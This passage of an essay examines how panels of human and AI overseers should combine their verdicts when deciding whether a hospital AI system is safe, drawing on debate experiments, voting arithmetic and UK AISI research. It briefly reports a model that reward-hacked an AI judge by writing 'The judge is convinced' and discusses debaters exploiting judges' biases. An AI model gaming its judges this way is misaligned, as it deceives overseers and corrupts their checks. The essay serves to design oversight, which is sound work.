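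Adding people to the panel is the other obvious way to get different errors. Li and colleagues calculated that 32 AI judges estimated the spread of human opinion as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would on the language tasks, and as well as 1.5 people would on toxic comments. A handful of people may therefore add a lot to a panel that must decide what the public would find acceptable. The result is weaker evidence that people would help find a hidden bug, because the task was to estimate human opinion.

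Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels of people and models would be more independent. A hospital could test this by having people and models separately judge past cases with known outcomes, then counting how often both were wrong on the same case.

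## How should a panel of AI overseers combine its verdicts?

A hospital that has chosen its judges, whether people, AI models or both, still needs an aggregation rule to combine their verdicts into one decision. The right rule depends on what kinds of mistakes the judges make. People and models seem to make different kinds, and the best evidence of this comes from an experiment in which both judged debates between AI systems.

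### Judging a debate between AI systems

Debate is a proposed way for people to oversee AI systems that know more than they do. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters argued over questions about a story that they could read but the judge couldn't. Human judges picked the right answer more often than AI judges did.

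Developers can also train a model on the judge's verdicts, and the model learns whatever persuades the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model that argued unopposed before an AI judge learned to write remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Longer debates helped weak judges most. Training with a weakened judge and an extra rebuttal turn gave nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and a shorter debate.

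### People improved by reading, not by talking

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, María Victoria Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies that most people know little about. One pair was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only dropped its research into them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds. The judges were 507 people recruited online and divided among five conditions. About half started with a false belief about the technology, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

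People who read a debate and judged alone improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct. Others questioned a single AI model that argued for one of the answers. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

| Human judges | Correct before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
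| Confidence-weighted vote, same 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| 127 people who then talked to each other | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| 105 people who then talked to two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Voting appears to do better than discussion in this experiment, but the researchers created the voting panels afterwards, by sorting people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counting their individual answers. These groups also started with lower scores than the people who went on to talk, so they had more room to improve.

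Majority voting also exaggerates any change that crosses the 50 percent line. If three independent people are each right 46 percent of the time, their majority is right only 44 percent of the time, but if each is right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right 65 percent of the time. The people in the 72 groups improved by a net 13 percentage points, while their majorities improved by 19. After the debate, a majority of three was about as accurate as one person in the row below it. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in two more of the 72 groups than a simple majority did, both before and after people read a debate.

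The result on discussion is firmer, because it compares the same people before and after they talked. After three to ten minutes in a chat room, their accuracy was almost unchanged, but their confidence had risen from 66 to 71. They had all read the same debate, though, so they had few new facts to give each other.

### Forced agreement hurt the AI panels

The AI judges already knew many of the answers, so Carro and colleagues instructed each judge to hold either a true or a false belief about the technology, so that about half would start out wrong. Most panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed panels used five models from three companies, and each judge in them had an invented personality.

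| AI judges | Correct before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, three copies | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
| Confidence-weighted vote, three copies | 52.5% | 55.3% | |
| Forced consensus, three copies | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Free discussion, three copies | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Free discussion, seven copies | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Free discussion, three mixed judges | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
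| Free discussion, seven mixed judges | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The first three rows count panel decisions and the others count individual judges. Only two changes during discussion were statistically significant, the drop under forced consensus and the rise among seven mixed judges.

Judges in the minority gave in 54 percent of the time when the panel had to agree, compared with 25 percent when they were free to differ. But the researchers scored a panel as wrong if it failed to reach agreement, even though a deadlocked panel that passes the case to a person hasn't made a wrong decision. Deadlock happened in 4.1 percent of cases, so it could account for most of the 4.9-point drop in accuracy.

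In the panels of seven copies, outnumbered judges gave up their answer 16.5 percent of the time when they were right and only 8.6 percent of the time when they were wrong. In the mixed panels of seven, they gave up right answers 11.1 percent of the time and wrong answers 27.8 percent of the time, so discussion there tended to correct mistakes. This could be due to the different models or to the invented personalities, since the experiment changed both together. The researchers also didn't try a plain vote among mixed judges, which might have done as well as discussion.

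These judges were told to hold a belief but to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so some of their stubbornness may come from following instructions. When judges had no planted beliefs, the debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 percent and lowered that of a small Gemma model from 72 to 48 percent. The order of the arguments also swayed small models. A Llama model was right 83 percent of the time when the correct side came first and 42 percent when it came second. A panel can partly cancel this bias by showing half of its judges the arguments in reverse order.

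### Seven verdicts under six rules

Suppose seven overseers each give a probability that the hospital's system is safe enough to use: 60, 60, 55, 55, 20, 10 and 5 percent. Four lean slightly toward approval and three are firmly against it.

| Rule | Result | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Approve, 4 to 3 | Each judge is right more often than wrong, and their errors overlap little |
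| Confidence-weighted vote | Reject, 2.65 to 2.30 | Surer judges are more often right |
| Median probability | 55 percent safe | Fewer than half of the judges are badly off |
| Average of log-odds | 32 percent safe | The stated probabilities are accurate, even the extreme ones |
| "Surprisingly popular" answer | Reject, if the judges expected more than four approvals | Judges with special knowledge realize that others lack it |
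| Unanimity to approve | Reject | Judges vote on their own evidence although any of them can block approval |

The confidence-weighted vote adds up the probabilities that the judges give to their own verdicts: 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.55 + 0.55 = 2.30 for approval and 0.80 + 0.90 + 0.95 = 2.65 for rejection. The median ignores how confident the three objectors are, which protects the panel from a wild guess but also discards a well-founded warning.

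Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and a probability of 5 percent means odds of 19 to 1 against. Averaging log-odds gives a lot of weight to probabilities near 0 or 100 percent. If the last overseer had given 0.1 percent instead of 5, the panel's figure would fall from 32 to 21 percent, so a panel using this rule may want to cap extreme answers. If the seven had each started from even odds and seen independent evidence, the panel should add their log-odds instead of averaging them, which would put the probability below 1 percent. Averaging is usually much closer to correct when the overseers have all read the same file.

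Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed the "surprisingly popular" rule in 2017. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer, and the rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes and expect most others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outnumbered. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted and wins. The rule can find the right answer when only a minority knows it, but not when nobody on the panel does.

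The evidence on confidence weighting is the most direct, but it is mixed. Human judges in the debate experiment got 61 percent of all answers right, and 74 percent of those they gave with a confidence of at least 75. AI judges with a planted false belief were more confident when they were wrong, because their confidence followed the belief. Even so, weighting raised the post-debate accuracy of seven-copy panels from 56.3 to 62.1 percent. It helped when most judges held the false belief (from 20.7 to 42.9 percent) and hurt when most held the true one (from 91.9 to 81.3 percent). The experiment included equal numbers of the two kinds of panel. At these rates, weighting improves overall accuracy only if most judges hold the false belief in more than about a third of panels. A hospital would have to find out from past cases how often that happens.

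### Why unanimity can let more mistakes through

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that requiring a unanimous verdict can make juries convict more innocent people, and that this effect can get worse as the jury grows. Requiring every AI judge to approve may therefore be less safe than it seems when a mistake could kill patients.

Their argument builds on the pivotal reasoning described earlier, which gives a doubtful judge a reason to approve under unanimity. But if everyone reasoned that way, the others' approvals would carry no information, and she should go back to her own evidence. The stable outcome is for doubtful judges to approve some of the time.

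Suppose seven judges are each right 70 percent of the time, the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each judge wants to approve if it is more likely safe than not. Let *s* be the chance that a judge with unfavorable evidence approves anyway. A judge then approves a safe system with probability 0.7 + 0.3*s* and an unsafe one with probability 0.3 + 0.7*s*. For doubtful judges to be undecided, the other six approvals must exactly balance their own evidence:

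*((0.7 + 0.3s) / (0.3 + 0.7s))⁶ = 0.7 / 0.3*

The solution is *s* ≈ 0.70. Each judge then approves an unsafe system with probability 0.79, and all seven do so with probability 0.79⁷, or about 19 percent. The panel rejects a safe system 48 percent of the time. A simple majority of judges who vote on their own evidence makes each mistake 13 percent of the time. Under unanimity, the rate of wrong approvals rises from 14 percent with three judges to 21 percent with thirteen.

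*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* defends the rule by adding two features of real juries that the model leaves out: jurors talk before they vote, and a split jury leads to a mistrial instead of an acquittal. In a hospital, the equivalent of a mistrial is ordering more tests when the panel is split. AI judges may not consider whether their own vote would decide the outcome, and a developer can reduce the risk that they do by asking each for a probability without telling it how the panel will combine the answers.

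### When a wrong approval costs more

If approving an unsafe system costs *A* and rejecting a safe one costs *R*, and the probability that the system is safe is *p*, then approval has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A* and rejection one of *pR*. Approval is cheaper when

*p > A / (A + R)*

With equal costs, the threshold is 50 percent. If a wrong approval is nine times as costly, it is 90 percent.

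A panel that only counts votes must convert this threshold into a margin of votes. If the judges are independent and each is right 70 percent of the time, each approval multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 7/3, and each rejection divides them by the same amount. Starting from even odds, a 4 to 3 vote for approval gives a 70 percent chance that the system is safe, and a 5 to 2 vote gives 93 percent. The hospital should therefore require at least five approvals out of seven. This rule would approve 2.9 percent of unsafe systems and 65 percent of safe ones.

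Requiring a unanimous vote would be stricter than the hospital needs. If the judges want to be 90 percent sure a system is safe before approving it, and vote strategically as in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, a unanimity rule approves only 0.5 percent of unsafe systems but also only 16 percent of safe ones. If approving an unsafe system is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the harm from rejecting so many safe systems outweighs the benefit of approving fewer unsafe ones. With a five-vote rule, these judges also have no reason to vote against their own evidence.

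The starting odds also matter. If four out of five systems that reach the panel are safe, even a 4 to 3 vote for approval leaves a probability just above 90 percent that the system is safe.

When reviewers' errors overlap, even a unanimous vote may not meet the threshold for approval. In the earlier example in which the hospital's file was misleading in one case out of five, the reviewers were also right 70 percent of the time overall. Starting from even odds, a 5 to 2 vote for approval in that example gives a 79.5 percent probability that the system is safe, and a 7 to 0 vote raises this only to 80 percent. If the threshold were 90 percent, no vote could justify approval, and the hospital would need evidence from outside the file, such as a new trial with older patients.

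AI judges also seem to err mostly toward approval. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI judges decided whether another model's answer was correct. In 14 of 20 test conditions, at least 70 percent of their errors were wrong answers that they accepted. That share depends partly on how many of the answers were wrong, but the stronger judges rejected correct answers in fewer than 5 percent of cases whenever they could read the debaters' arguments.

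With such lenient judges, a rejection should count for more than an approval. Suppose a judge approves 95 percent of good work and 30 percent of bad work. Its approval multiplies the odds that the work is good by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, while its rejection divides them by 0.70/0.05, or 14. If the judges' errors are independent, two approvals multiply the odds by about 10, so one rejection outweighs both. Starting from even odds, a 2 to 1 vote for approval leaves only a 42 percent chance that the work is good. To weight votes this way, an organization has to measure both error rates on cases with known answers.

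### When every judge leans the same way

Pooling verdicts amplifies whatever tendency the judges share. If seven independent judges are each right 55 percent of the time, their majority is right about 61 percent of the time. If a persuasive argument lowers each judge's accuracy to 45 percent, the majority's accuracy falls to about 39 percent. A panel of 101 would be right 84 percent of the time in the first case and 16 percent in the second, even though no judge had spoken to another.

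A misleading argument can plausibly affect people about this much. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: a longer argument, technical jargon, logical fallacies, or an attempt to fix the judge's attention on an early claim. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

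The tricks shifted judgments 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. If a trick favored the wrong side and lowered the accuracy of each of seven judges from 55 to 46.4 percent, the accuracy of their majority vote would fall from 61 to 42 percent.

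The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models and had pushed none of them the other way. They had also told the debaters which tricks to use. The result therefore shows that people are vulnerable to slanted arguments selected for their effect. Training a model to win debates might also select for such arguments, but the study didn't measure how often trained models would produce them.

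People were also right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. This is weaker evidence because the speaking order never changed within a story, so the comparison is between two stories and two others that may have been harder.

Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist of things to assess before they decide, such as whether the evidence supports each claim. They didn't test one, and people who look for physical evidence unprompted may be better detectives anyway.

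The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats errors that people share as a central weakness of debate. In a sketch of how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, UK AISI assumes that judges' random mistakes will cancel out during training but their systematic ones will not. It lists finding the right number and type of judges as one way to improve human input.

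In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Geoffrey Irving asked whether debate could still work if people are wrong on some small share of questions and nobody knows which. In his proposal, one debater, Alice, defends a claim and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may overwrite the human judges' answers to the same share of questions that people might be wrong about. Alice can then win only if her argument holds up no matter which answers Bob changes. A safety argument that depends on a single human judgment would fail, while one with several separate lines of support might survive.

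Irving points out that the limit depends on which questions one counts. People may be wrong on only 1 percent of ordinary questions, but trained debaters could steer toward that 1 percent. A panel's record on routine cases may therefore be a poor guide to cases that an AI system has shaped to win approval. A commenter asked how to measure the error rate on questions without known answers. Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time could provide some evidence, and that developers might otherwise raise the allowance until the system stopped being useful and then lower it a little.

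UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists as open questions whether developers should weight human ratings by confidence, pool several raters' judgments, or let raters talk before rating. The debate experiment by Carro and colleagues gives early answers, at least for short factual disputes.

### A procedure and the evidence for each step

The sequence below combines the best-supported safeguards. It resembles the nominal group technique, but it starts with verdicts instead of ideas.

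| Step | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Each overseer seals a verdict, with a probability and reasons | Tested on AI panels | Voting without contact usually did at least as well as debate among judges |
| 2. The chair records the split | Tested on AI panels | In Shu's experiment, one exchange erased nearly all disagreement |
| 3. Someone checks contested cases against outside evidence | Tested on AI panels, in one small experiment | Partial software tests corrected two sealed decisions, and none after the judges had seen each other's verdicts |
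| 4. Overseers exchange facts but not verdicts | Tested only on people | People found the best option more often when they saw all the facts before forming a preference |
| 5. Everyone seals a second vote | Tested on AI panels, with mixed results | Discussion helped seven mixed judges but not copies of one model |
| 6. The chair keeps both votes and applies a threshold set in advance | Inferred | The arithmetic of costs and overlapping errors |

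None of these experiments tested the whole sequence. The fourth step is the least certain for AI models because sharing reports misled the agents in the simulated trading firm, but those reports contained opinions as well as facts. A developer could use a separate program to remove the opinions before passing the facts on, but this is also untested. If the overseers start with different files, they should also exchange facts before the first vote.

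The third step needs an addition, because shared errors often go unnoticed in unanimous votes. The chair could send a random sample of unanimous approvals for the same outside check. Human auditors who see almost nothing but good work may stop paying attention, a problem that the UK AISI agenda also raises. Mixing in past failures with known flaws might keep them alert and would also show how often the panel misses such flaws.

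The full procedure is too slow for routine work. Laddha and colleagues note that their best single judge had nearly the same accuracy as a three-judge panel and needed a third of the computation. An organization that screens thousands of small outputs a day may do better to use one strong judge and good tests, and to keep the panel for decisions such as whether to use a system at all.

The two sealed votes will sometimes disagree. Suppose the hospital's overseers first vote 4 to 3 against the system and then 6 to 1 for it. The chair should ask the three who switched what changed their minds. They might point to an appendix showing that all the missed strokes came from one faulty scanner. If someone checks this and it is true, the hospital has good reason to rely on the second vote. If the three can only say that the others seemed convinced, the hospital should treat the panel as still divided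 4 to 3 against.
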